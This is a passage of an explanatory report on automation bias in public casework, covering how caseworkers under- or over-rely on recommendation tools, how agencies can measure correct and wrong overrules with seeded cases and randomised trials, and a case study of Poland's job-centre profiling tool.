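# Training, instruction and overrule rights as remedies for automation bias in public casework

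## What automation bias is and what overruling a tool requires

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, although available information shows that the machine is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It is now also a concern in welfare offices, job centres and courts, where public agencies use recommendation tools. This software scores or sorts a case and suggests a decision, but a human makes the decision. The human usually has an overrule right, which is the formal power to decide against the recommendation. European law, including the EU's AI Act, treats this human oversight as effective quality control. Ruschemeier and Hondrich challenge that assumption on psychological grounds in *Government Information Quarterly*.

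For example, a clerk at a job centre registers a woman who has lost her job, asks her a set of interview questions and picks her answers from a list. The software combines them with her age, education and time out of work and places her in one of three categories, which determines the support she can apply for. The clerk's screen has one button to accept the category and one to change it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a system of this kind that Polish job centres used; the woman is fictional. She names illness as her main obstacle to work, the clerk chooses "health" from the list, and the software puts her in the category for people furthest from employment, who get the least help. Her file also holds a doctor's letter declaring her fit for work from next month, which the software does not read. The clerk can open the letter in a few clicks and has the power to correct the category.

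### Too much trust, too little, and trust that depends on the person

If the clerk accepts the wrong category without opening the letter, he makes a commission error, which means he acts on a wrong recommendation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which maps how public decision tools can cause harm, lists the same error for a tool called Avola. In that scenario, a caseworker approves an erroneous recommendation, although citizens are assured in the public register of algorithms that caseworkers have the final say. Because the scenario comes from a mapping exercise, it doesn't show how often caseworkers do this.

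An omission error means missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose software in a benefits office marks files for a second look but misses one in which the office has counted the same income twice. The caseworker, seeing no mark, pays the claimant too little. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, link omission errors to software that gives alerts and commission errors to software that gives recommendations. They add that officials can also go wrong with accurate output, by giving one score so much weight that they neglect other relevant facts, or by using the output for a decision it was not meant to support.

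Complacency is checking an automated function less than its reliability warrants. A caseworker who used to read every file to the end but now reads only the summary is complacent, even though she may go for weeks without a mistake. Because the tool is usually right, her reduced checking causes no errors until the tool is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays the central role in both.

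People can also trust a tool too little, rejecting its advice when following it would lead to better decisions. This is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business-school students had done, based on their applications. Some participants first saw a series of forecasts from a statistical model, along with the true results. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In a job centre, an averse clerk might remember one absurd category the tool assigned and rely on his own impressions from then on, with worse results than the tool would have given him.

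Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it fits one's own beliefs or stereotypes. A clerk might accept a low category for a migrant jobseeker at once, yet reread the whole file when the software gives the same category to someone from his home town. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a Dutch experiment in which participants deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were more likely to rely on a low predicted score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The overrule rate of a clerk who does this can look normal, because it is the share of all recommendations that he overrules and doesn't distinguish between the people they concern.

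### From the cockpit to the caseworker's desk

Kazim and Tomlinson trace the idea of automation bias to work on cockpit crews in the 1980s. They trace the definition still widely used to a 1996 chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described a tendency to use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this definition, the user's mistake begins before the decision, when she stops looking carefully for information.

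Their research group then measured how often this happens. In one experiment, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

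The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, which the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Students overall underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82 per cent when it was 94, so overrating it does not explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, so removing the aid would have prevented these errors but caused a larger number of others.

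These participants were students with ten minutes of practice, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing the 1999 article on this work, calls them flight crews. In a related study, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of modern airliners fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Some pilots later "remembered" signals that they had expected to see but that had not been there. This matters for any agency that relies on staff to report afterwards what they checked.

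It is uncertain how far the cockpit findings apply to casework. Pilots can see clearly and immediately from a gauge that a directive is wrong. Caseworkers can seldom see this from a jobseeker's file, and nobody learns for months, if at all, whether the category was right, which should make errors harder to catch. Ruschemeier, in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023), argues that the risk grows where people routinely make large numbers of similar decisions. She uses job placement as her example, but her analysis is legal and does not measure the risk.

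Some evidence points the other way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of decision aids in the courts, finds no sign in the available studies that judges over-rely on them. The Dutch teacher experiment was one of three, with 2,854 participants in total, and people in all three were no more likely to follow a prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. Kazim and Tomlinson caution that the participants were not used to working with such tools, and that the last experiment, with civil servants, followed a national scandal over an algorithm in childcare benefits. That test also does not fully address the problem of the job centre, because someone can defer equally to algorithms and human experts and still miss most of the errors of both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the bias as persisting with newer AI tools and says its size appears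 to vary by task, interface and accountability. An agency therefore cannot infer its own error rate from an experiment done elsewhere.

### What the clerk has to do to correct one error

The clerk has to get through several steps to change the woman's category, and if he fails at any of them, the wrong category stands.

He must first notice a reason for doubt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong and can miss them through lapses of attention, weak motivation or poor training. In this case the cues are faint. "Health" is a common answer and the lowest category is a common result, so nothing on the screen looks odd.

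Then he must find the contrary evidence, which here means opening the scanned letter. Kazim and Tomlinson report that automation bias becomes more likely when the software's output is complicated to verify. A letter in the same window is easy to check, but even a clerk who has doubts may not read one that is in another department's system, behind a separate login.

Once the clerk has found the letter, he must judge that it outweighs the score, which takes some knowledge of what went into the score. If he believes that the software has already taken the medical documents into account, he may read the letter and still accept the category. Skitka's report distinguishes two ways people make a commission error. They may fail to look for other information, or they may see it and discount it in favour of the automated advice. Putting the letter in front of the clerk helps with the first failure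 but does little about the second.

He must also know that he is allowed to overrule the tool, and when. He must record the change, perhaps with written reasons, and bear the consequences, such as the extra minutes, a supervisor's question, or the blame if the woman is still out of work a year later. He can often avoid all of this by accepting the recommendation.

A formal overrule right only permits a clerk to change the tool's result, and he still needs a button on the screen to do it. The right does not ensure that he knows about the permission or understands its limits, and it does not help him notice, find or weigh the evidence. It also does not protect him afterwards unless the agency has separately ensured that overruling carries no penalty.

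Philosophical work on oversight makes a similar division. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), hold that an overseer needs all four of the following to be effective: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overrule right grants causal power, but the clerk who never opens the letter still lacks epistemic access, and the one who suspects an error but will not make the effort to correct it lacks fitting intentions. Causal power can also be limited in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists resources among the requirements for intervening, and a clerk with a full waiting room may not have time to use the override button.

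### Instruction, practice and process design

Agencies have three broad ways to supply what the right leaves out, and it is easy to lump two of them together as "training".

Instruction means telling staff how the tool works, that it can be wrong and when to overrule it, without having them practise. For example, a briefing might explain that the software does not read scanned letters. Instruction can clearly help staff know that they may overrule the tool and weigh its score. It is much less clear that it helps them notice the one bad file in a morning of ordinary ones, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

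Practice means working through cases. The form that matters most here is error-exposure training, in which staff work on cases where the tool is wrong and are told so afterwards. A clerk might sort thirty old files, accept a wrong category in four of them, and then be shown which four and why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats training on known-wrong cases as part of an overseer's competence. But experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that seeing a model err can drive people away from it even when it is the better forecaster, so a course built on the tool's mistakes could lead clerks to reject good advice along with bad.

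Process design changes the steps of the decision or the conditions of work, but not what the clerk knows. One example is a judge-first procedure, which requires the caseworker to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among the known interventions, together with requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, keeping workloads low enough for deliberation, and auditing a sample of the cases in which staff agreed with the tool. Such changes mainly affect how hard it is to find the letter, how long the clerk has to read it, and what happens to him if he acts on it, which training cannot easily change.

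An agency that already gives caseworkers the right to overrule a tool can test whether adding guidance helps them catch more errors without rejecting more good recommendations. It needs to measure the correct-overrule rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers overrule, and the wrong-overrule rate, which is the share of right recommendations that they overrule.

Counting only the errors that caseworkers catch can't show whether a course improved their decisions, because they may also have rejected more correct recommendations. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and that every overruled error ends in the right decision. Without guidance, caseworkers overrule 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 98 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had never overruled the tool. A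 course then doubles the number of errors caught, to 40. If caseworkers still reject only 18 right recommendations, wrong decisions fall to 78. If the course has only made them more suspicious and they now reject 108 right ones, wrong decisions rise to 168.

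## How to measure whether caseworkers catch the tool's errors

An agency whose software stores both the recommendation and the final decision can easily count how often caseworkers overrule the tool. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations in its guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* to analyse how often and why human reviewers accept or reject the output. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they assessed the case, the decisions may in effect count as automated. But the number of overrules is a poor measure of whether caseworkers catch errors, because it includes both correct and mistaken overrules.

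### Two offices with the same overrule rate

Let e be the tool's error rate, which is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the correct-overrule rate and w the wrong-overrule rate. Assume for now that there are only two possible decisions, so that overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. Good overrules then make up a share e·c of all cases and bad overrules a share (1 − e)·w, which gives

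overrule rate = e·c + (1 − e)·w

The final decision is right when the caseworker accepts a right recommendation or overrules a wrong one:

final accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e·c

If caseworkers accepted every recommendation, accuracy would be 1 − e. Subtracting this from the formula gives the change in accuracy from overruling, e·c − (1 − e)·w. Overruling improves accuracy only if this difference is positive, which means that more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong.

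Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases with a tool that gets 100 of them wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled (of 100) | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overruled (of 900) | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Overrule rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Correct-overrule rate (c) | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong-overrule rate (w) | 1.1% | 5% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 93% | 86% | 90% |

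A manager who sees only the overrule rate cannot tell these offices apart, yet office A makes more right decisions than the tool would alone, and office B makes fewer. In office B, c and w are equal, so staff overrule right recommendations as readily as wrong ones. They would have done just as well by overruling 50 files at random. w matters a great deal when the tool is usually right. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a one-point rise in w cancels the gain from a nine-point rise in c.

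The overrule rate sets an upper limit on the share of the tool's errors that caseworkers catch (c). They can't overrule more wrong recommendations than they overrule in total, so c can't exceed the overrule rate divided by the tool's error rate (e). If they overrule 1 per cent of recommendations from a tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, they catch at most a tenth of its errors.

When a tool has three categories, a clerk can reject the wrong one and choose another wrong one, so e·c in the formula has to be multiplied by the share of good overrules that end in the right category. Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. An agency that considers a wrongly refused benefit worse than a wrongly granted one should calculate c and w separately for recommendations to refuse and to grant.

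Agreement with the tool is also a poor measure of its influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75 per cent of those cases, but it also matched what the tool would have recommended in about 70 per cent of the other cases, so most of the agreement would have happened without the tool.

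Some laboratory studies also fail to measure whether people catch an AI's errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The review kept 22 studies from 729 search results and excluded several others because they recorded only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the advice. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so these results come mostly from people unlike caseworkers.

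Many experiments ask participants to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use both answers. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that participants keep after seeing wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that participants change after seeing right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term over-reliance for giving up a right answer after wrong advice, and incorrect self-reliance for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

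These measures need a recorded first judgement. A caseworker who sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the file has no first judgement to record, and asking her to make one would change the process the agency wants to measure. The agency can calculate c and w without a first judgement, but a low c can mean either that the recommendation misled staff or that they could not have decided such cases correctly even without it. To find out which, the agency can have another group decide the same cases without a recommendation. In Skitka's flying experiment, the students without the automated aid served as this comparison group.

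### Why ordinary files don't show which recommendations were wrong

Calculating c and w requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Sometimes a second person can work this out from the file. For example, they can check whether an office counted the same income twice, and the answer does not depend on what the caseworker decided. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call such tasks diagnostic and contrast them with prognostic tasks, which concern what people will do in the future. Many recommendation tools in casework are prognostic, predicting who will stay unemployed or which child will come to harm.

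When a tool predicts an outcome, the agency sees the outcome only under the decision it took. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court if released. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier human decisions determine which cases have an observed outcome (the "label"). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions and describes it as pervasive outside criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for the reports that staff chose to investigate.

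The caseworker's decision can also change the outcome. Suppose the tool predicts that a man will be out of work for a year, the caseworker accepts this and sends him on a course, and he has a job within three months. Nobody can tell from his file whether the prediction was wrong or the course worked.

Comparing people with similar files is not a reliable way to fill in missing outcomes when caseworkers know things the files don't contain. A clerk may overrule a low category because she learned in conversation that the jobseeker already had an interview lined up, in which case that jobseeker differs from others whose files look the same. For certain ways of counting errors in this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range within which the true figure must lie. To get a single figure, it has to assume that, among people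 with the same recorded details, the decision is unrelated to the missing outcome. That is a strong assumption about experienced staff, whose judgement is valuable largely because they notice what the record leaves out.

An agency has to define a wrong recommendation before it can measure whether caseworkers catch one. Even complete knowledge of outcomes would not settle which decisions were right. Rambjer (2025) notes in *Prediction versus Discretion* that Sweden's employment service aims both to help the jobseekers most at risk and to raise overall employment, and these aims can favour different people. For a predictive tool, a workable definition is a recommendation that a competent assessor with the full file and the agency's rules would reject. If a jobseeker with a predicted 80 per cent risk of long-term unemployment finds work in a month, that does not make the prediction wrong, since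 one in five such people should avoid long-term unemployment. But her score may well be wrong if it leaves out a doctor's letter declaring her fit for work, whatever happens to her later.

### Ways round the missing answers

The most direct method is to place seeded cases, which have deliberately wrong recommendations, among ordinary ones, so the agency knows which recommendations staff should have overruled. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material, lists a similar check, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that human review is meaningful.

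Airports have used seeding on a large scale for years. Their X-ray systems project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto pictures of real passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them, and record whether the security officer reports the item. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. Officers who found more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Support for this link is good but not uniform, since an earlier study they cite found it in one data set but not in another.

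The airport method of projecting threats onto bags measures misses but not false alarms, so it corresponds to c but not w. Buser and colleagues note that systems that insert whole stored images, including some of harmless bags, can measure both. An agency should likewise add test cases in which the tool's recommendation is known to be right, preferably ones that look a little suspicious.

Blind second review uses real files instead. A second caseworker decides each file again without seeing the first decision or the recommendation, which might lead her into the same error. Reviewing every file would be expensive, but the agency can review all the overruled files, since they are few, and a random sample of the rest. In office A, reviewers would find that 40 of the 50 overrules were good. If they then drew 100 of the 950 accepted files and found 6 with wrong recommendations, the agency would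 estimate about 57 missed errors in all and a c of roughly 41 per cent, close to the true 40. Sampling error alone means that the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent, and narrowing that range would require reviewing more accepted files. Reviewers can also be wrong, for example by rejecting a good overrule because they never met the claimant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that, when outcomes depend on the decision, randomising whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation lets an analyst work out how much it changes the number of errors, even though the number itself remains unknown. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people with the tool's advice and 700 of another 1,000 without it. With the advice, 140 of those released offend and 560 do not. Without it, 160 offend and 540 do not. The judge's errors are the people who offended after release plus those who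 faced cash bail although they would not have offended. The second group cannot be counted directly, but it equals everyone who would not have offended if released, minus the 560 or 540 who were released and did not. Randomisation makes that unknown total about the same on both sides. The errors are therefore the total minus 420 with the advice and the total minus 380 without it, so the advice prevented 40 errors.

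This method works only if the advice affects people solely through the judge's decision, so the arrestee must not learn whether the judge saw it. In the Dane County trial, the judge's misclassification rate was almost the same with and without the tool. An office can use the same subtraction to test training if it randomly assigns cases to trained and untrained staff. This gives the change in total errors but doesn't separate c from w.

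Some agencies already distribute cases almost at random, which analysts call as-if random assignment. Jobseekers in Sweden book a time slot and the employment service then assigns a caseworker, which allowed Rambjer to compare the results of caseworkers who often depart from the algorithm with those of colleagues who rarely do. This method places no burden on claimants and uses real decisions, but it requires many caseworkers and is unreliable if supervisors quietly steer difficult cases to their best people.

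Occasionally a malfunction creates a natural experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-welfare tool display some wrong scores, which later allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare staff decisions with both the scores shown and the scores that should have been shown. They note that a randomised field trial would not have been ethically feasible. Any agency can prepare for such a fault by storing each recommendation exactly as it appeared on the screen, since a later recalculation may not reproduce it.

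### Testing a training programme

An agency shouldn't assume that a training course works just because it looks sensible. Among 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which an intervention improved people's reliance on AI advice, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no explicit effect.

Closed files from the agency's own archive, with names and identifying details changed, make the best test cases. Two experienced assessors should decide each file independently, and the agency should keep only those on which they agree. The planted errors should resemble ones the tool really makes, such as ignoring a scanned letter. They also need to be difficult enough to catch, because if staff find nearly all of them before the course, scores have almost no room to improve afterwards. Buser and colleagues found that airport officers' scores were dependable only where the officers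 detected fewer than 90 per cent of the items on average. Since staff remember striking cases, the agency needs a separate set of similar difficulty for each round of testing.

Before anyone takes the course, all participants work through a set of cases during their normal duties. If the logs from this baseline show that nobody opens the decisive document, moving the document may be better than training people to check it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose tracking this kind of checking, along with planted errors, to study reliance on large language models. In casework, the same logs would separate clerks who never opened the document from those who opened it and still followed the software.

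The agency should then choose at random which caseworkers take the course first, and the rest can take it after the trial. It should not rely on volunteers, because people who sign up for training on a tool's errors may already be more careful than their colleagues. If trained caseworkers are likely to pass on what they learned, the agency should randomise whole offices instead of individuals.

After the course, both groups work through a new set of cases, and the agency scores both kinds of error. It must then weight the results by the tool's real error rate, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of wrong recommendations than ordinary work does. Suppose untrained staff catch 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrule 2 per cent of correct ones, while trained staff catch 45 per cent and wrongly overrule 4 per cent. In a test where half the recommendations are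 wrong, the trained group is more accurate, at 70.5 per cent against 64. At a real error rate of 10 per cent, the trained group is slightly less accurate, at 90.9 per cent against 91.2.

A test with an error in every second case will also probably overstate the share of errors that staff catch in their normal work, because people are less likely to spot a target when it is rare. Buser and colleagues call this the target prevalence effect. Planting errors at a rate close to the tool's own error rate avoids the problem but makes the trial longer. If 2 per cent of a clerk's cases contain a planted error and she decides 20 cases a day, she will need more than twelve working days, on average, to meet five of them.

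The final step is to repeat the test some months later, with new cases and no reminder. A clerk who has just spent a morning hearing about the tool's mistakes will be on her guard that week, but the agency needs the training to still affect her work months later. Researchers have already tested physicians by planting errors in AI advice, and an agency needs to add the later test to that method.

### How many caseworkers a trial needs

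Small trials can easily miss a useful effect. Suppose an agency wants to detect a rise in c from 30 to 45 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the "power" of the trial) of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of judgements in each group, or arm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

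These are judgements on seeded cases with wrong recommendations, and the formula treats each one as independent. But judgements by the same caseworker are not independent, because a careful caseworker tends to be careful every time. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one caseworker's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (all the same). With five seeded cases per caseworker and a correlation of 0.2, the agency must multiply 160 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. That makes 288 judgements per arm, from about 58 caseworkers.

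Giving each caseworker ten seeded cases instead of five reduces the requirement only to about 45 caseworkers per arm, because each further judgement from the same person adds less information. The correlation between one person's judgements is a guess until it is measured at baseline. The airport results imply a correlation of only about 0.02, which would reduce the requirement to 35 caseworkers per arm, but airport officers all pass the same certification and do one narrow task. Randomising offices instead of individual caseworkers requires a much larger sample. With 20 caseworkers in each office and a correlation of 0.05 between the judgements of different colleagues in the same office, the trial needs about eleven offices per arm, or 220 caseworkers.

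The wrong-overrule rate, w, is harder to measure precisely. If the tool's error rate is 10 per cent, a rise in w of only 1.7 percentage points cancels the whole benefit of raising c from 30 to 45 per cent. To detect that rise from a base of 2 per cent, a trial needs about 1,550 correct recommendations per arm, before allowing for similarity between judgements by the same person. No agency will write that many test cases, but it can use ordinary cases instead and have blind reviewers examine both groups' overrules during the trial.

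### What can go wrong with seeded cases

The gravest risk is that a claimant may lose money or help because the agency planted a wrong recommendation in a live file and the caseworker accepted it. Using fictitious claimants avoids this, provided that the software stops every test decision before it triggers a letter or a payment. Handling these test cases still takes working time, so real claimants wait a little longer. Fictitious claimants also don't suit a job centre where the clerk interviews people in person, unless the agency hires actors or tests staff on written files away from the counter. The agency must keep test decisions out of its statistics and out of any data used to retrain the tool. In its audit material, the ICO asks for controls against this kind of contamination, in which human review introduces errors into the system's later decisions.

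An agency that insists on planting errors in live files could do as airports do when they test baggage screeners, and correct the recommendation as soon as the caseworker has decided. She would then decide again before anything leaves the office. But telling her that she missed an error also trains her. In a trial, the untrained group would learn from this feedback too, so the course would look less effective than it is. Immediate feedback is therefore suitable for routine monitoring, but in a trial the agency should withhold it until the last round is over.

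Staff may also see seeded cases as traps, especially if managers use the scores against individuals. Airports do use individual scores. European rules require extra training for officers whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports add rewards or penalties. But those scores rest on many items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 events per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means that scores differ only because people really differ. For decisions that affect individuals, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Five seeded cases per clerk would give about 0.56 even with the intraclass correlation of 0.2 assumed above, and about 0.1 with the airport figure, which is too unreliable for ranking clerks. The agency should report results by group, and should tell staff beforehand that test cases exist and what it will do with the scores. The airport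 officers knew about their test items, and their scores still predicted their performance on the covert tests.

Staff who know about the tests may learn to recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 projected images. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a weapon lying where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65 per cent for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8 per cent for items projected onto bags. The researchers worried that officers might come to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons.

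Clerks may recognise a planted paper file. A recycled case may mention a benefit that no longer exists, or the same doctor may sign every decisive letter. A clerk who notices will catch the planted errors but still miss the real ones, so the measured c will be too high. Replacing cases regularly helps; the airport that Buser and colleagues studied renewed at least a tenth of its images each year. After the trial, the agency can also ask participants to pick out the test cases from a pile that mixes them with real ones. If they do clearly better than chance, the measured c probably overstates how often they catch errors in ordinary work.

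## Overrule rights that caseworkers hardly used

From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Polish job centres had the right to overrule a recommendation tool that sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, but they rarely did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites ministry figures showing that clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports early statistics of just under 1 in 100. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections at below 4 per cent, so the exact rate is uncertain.

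Research on the job centres suggests several reasons, other than too much trust in the software, why clerks rarely overruled it. Training would help with only some of them.

### What a profile decided

The labour ministry began work on the tool in 2012, when Poland had more than two million unemployed people and little money for training and other employment programmes. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, fewer than 13 per cent of the registered unemployed received such help in 2011, although about 90 per cent belonged to groups with legal priority for it. Clerks had to choose among them, and the ministry presented the software as a more objective and uniform way to do so. The ministry also left the final decision to the clerk. AlgorithmWatch considers this a contradiction, because clerks who use their own judgement will not all decide alike.

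The software used 24 questions. It took the answers to eight, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from the job centre's records. The clerk asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the answers from fixed lists. The software gave each answer 0 to 8 points, with more points for poorer prospects, and combined them into two scores. One described the person's distance from the labour market and the other her readiness to return to it. The software then assigned a profile using fixed cut-offs for the scores. The shares in this table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

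| Profile | Share of the unemployed | What the person could apply for |
|---|---|---|
| I (best prospects) | 2% | A limited range, including a grant to start a business, and profile II services in exceptional cases |
| II (average prospects) | 65% | The widest range, including training, careers advice and subsidised work |
| III (poorest prospects) | 33% | No regular programmes, only special programmes and outsourced services that job centres rarely offered |

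A third of the unemployed therefore had almost no access to help. In one office, clerks saw some people in profile III only twice a year, but saw people in profile II as often as once a week. Jobseekers had no right to appeal their profile, so they depended largely on the clerk to correct a mistake.

It is hard to say what counted as a mistake. According to the statute, which Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) quotes in its ruling on the tool, the profile should indicate the range of help appropriate to the person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the ministry had tuned the formula to produce a planned split, with 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. The ministry did no statistical analysis to link the profiles to people's needs or to estimate their chances of finding work. In 2015 it changed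 the planned split to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, which it expected to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, so a jobseeker could move to another profile although nothing about her had changed.

### What the ministry told clerks

The ministry gave job centres a handbook that explained the purpose of profiling and the steps involved. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the handbook told clerks they could change a profile when they sensed that a jobseeker's attitude didn't match her answers. This advice made clerks suspicious of the jobseeker rather than of the software. It would not have helped the clerk in the fictional example, who needed to know that the software ignored the doctor's letter in the woman's file.

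The ministry also advised clerks to hide from jobseekers the questionnaire and the list of possible answers, because it feared jobseekers would lie to get a better profile. It refused to publish the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. This secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside the ministry to work out which circumstances the software handles badly.

Clerks had to type a justification into the system to change a profile, but not to accept one. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes.

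Many clerks knew how to change a profile, since 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once, but they rarely did. In 2014 a clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and at a rate of 0.58 per cent that comes to one or two changed profiles per caseload. Clerks who had already changed a profile would have learned nothing new from being told that they had an overrule right.

### Why clerks left the results alone

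AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason clerks hardly used their right to overrule. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics for December 2014, which left about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Spending one minute reading a doctor's letter would have taken up at least a quarter of such an interview. The pressure was greatest at the start, when job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Many clerks also held the interviews in shared rooms, where neither they nor the jobseekers could concentrate well.

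AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add that the ministry could see every change in the system and might check the justification. A clerk who accepted a wrong profile ran much less risk, because he could say he had followed the software.

Clerks may also have seen little point in overruling. Moving someone from profile III to profile II only let them apply for a programme that had too few places. The government paid extra money to job centres with good results, and the centres could distribute it as staff bonuses. Managers therefore had a reason to give the places to people who were likely to find work anyway. Some clerks believed that most people in profile III had registered only for the free health insurance. One welcomed the category because, she said, "I don't have to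 take care of them". A clerk who thinks this way has little reason to look for people the software has wrongly put there.

High trust in the software is a less convincing explanation. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks were reluctant to overrule a tool they criticised. It found that their reluctance depended on context, including policy and working conditions. In interviews, clerks may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit that they didn't look, but the ministry's statistics also show time pressure.

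Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on automated systems and neglected the setting in which caseworkers decide. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish tool identifies four groups of factors that affect oversight, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It is easy to find examples of each in the job centres:

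- **Policy:** the ministry gave clerks the final say but wanted uniform results.
- **Organisation:** caseloads were high, and clerks worried about how supervisors would react.
- **Professionalism:** clerks had different ideas of their role. Niklas reports that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment.
- **Technology:** the software demanded a reason for each change and warned clerks that it kept a record.

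A course could change how clerks understand their role and teach them what the software overlooks, but it would not give them longer interviews or remove the warning from the screen.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

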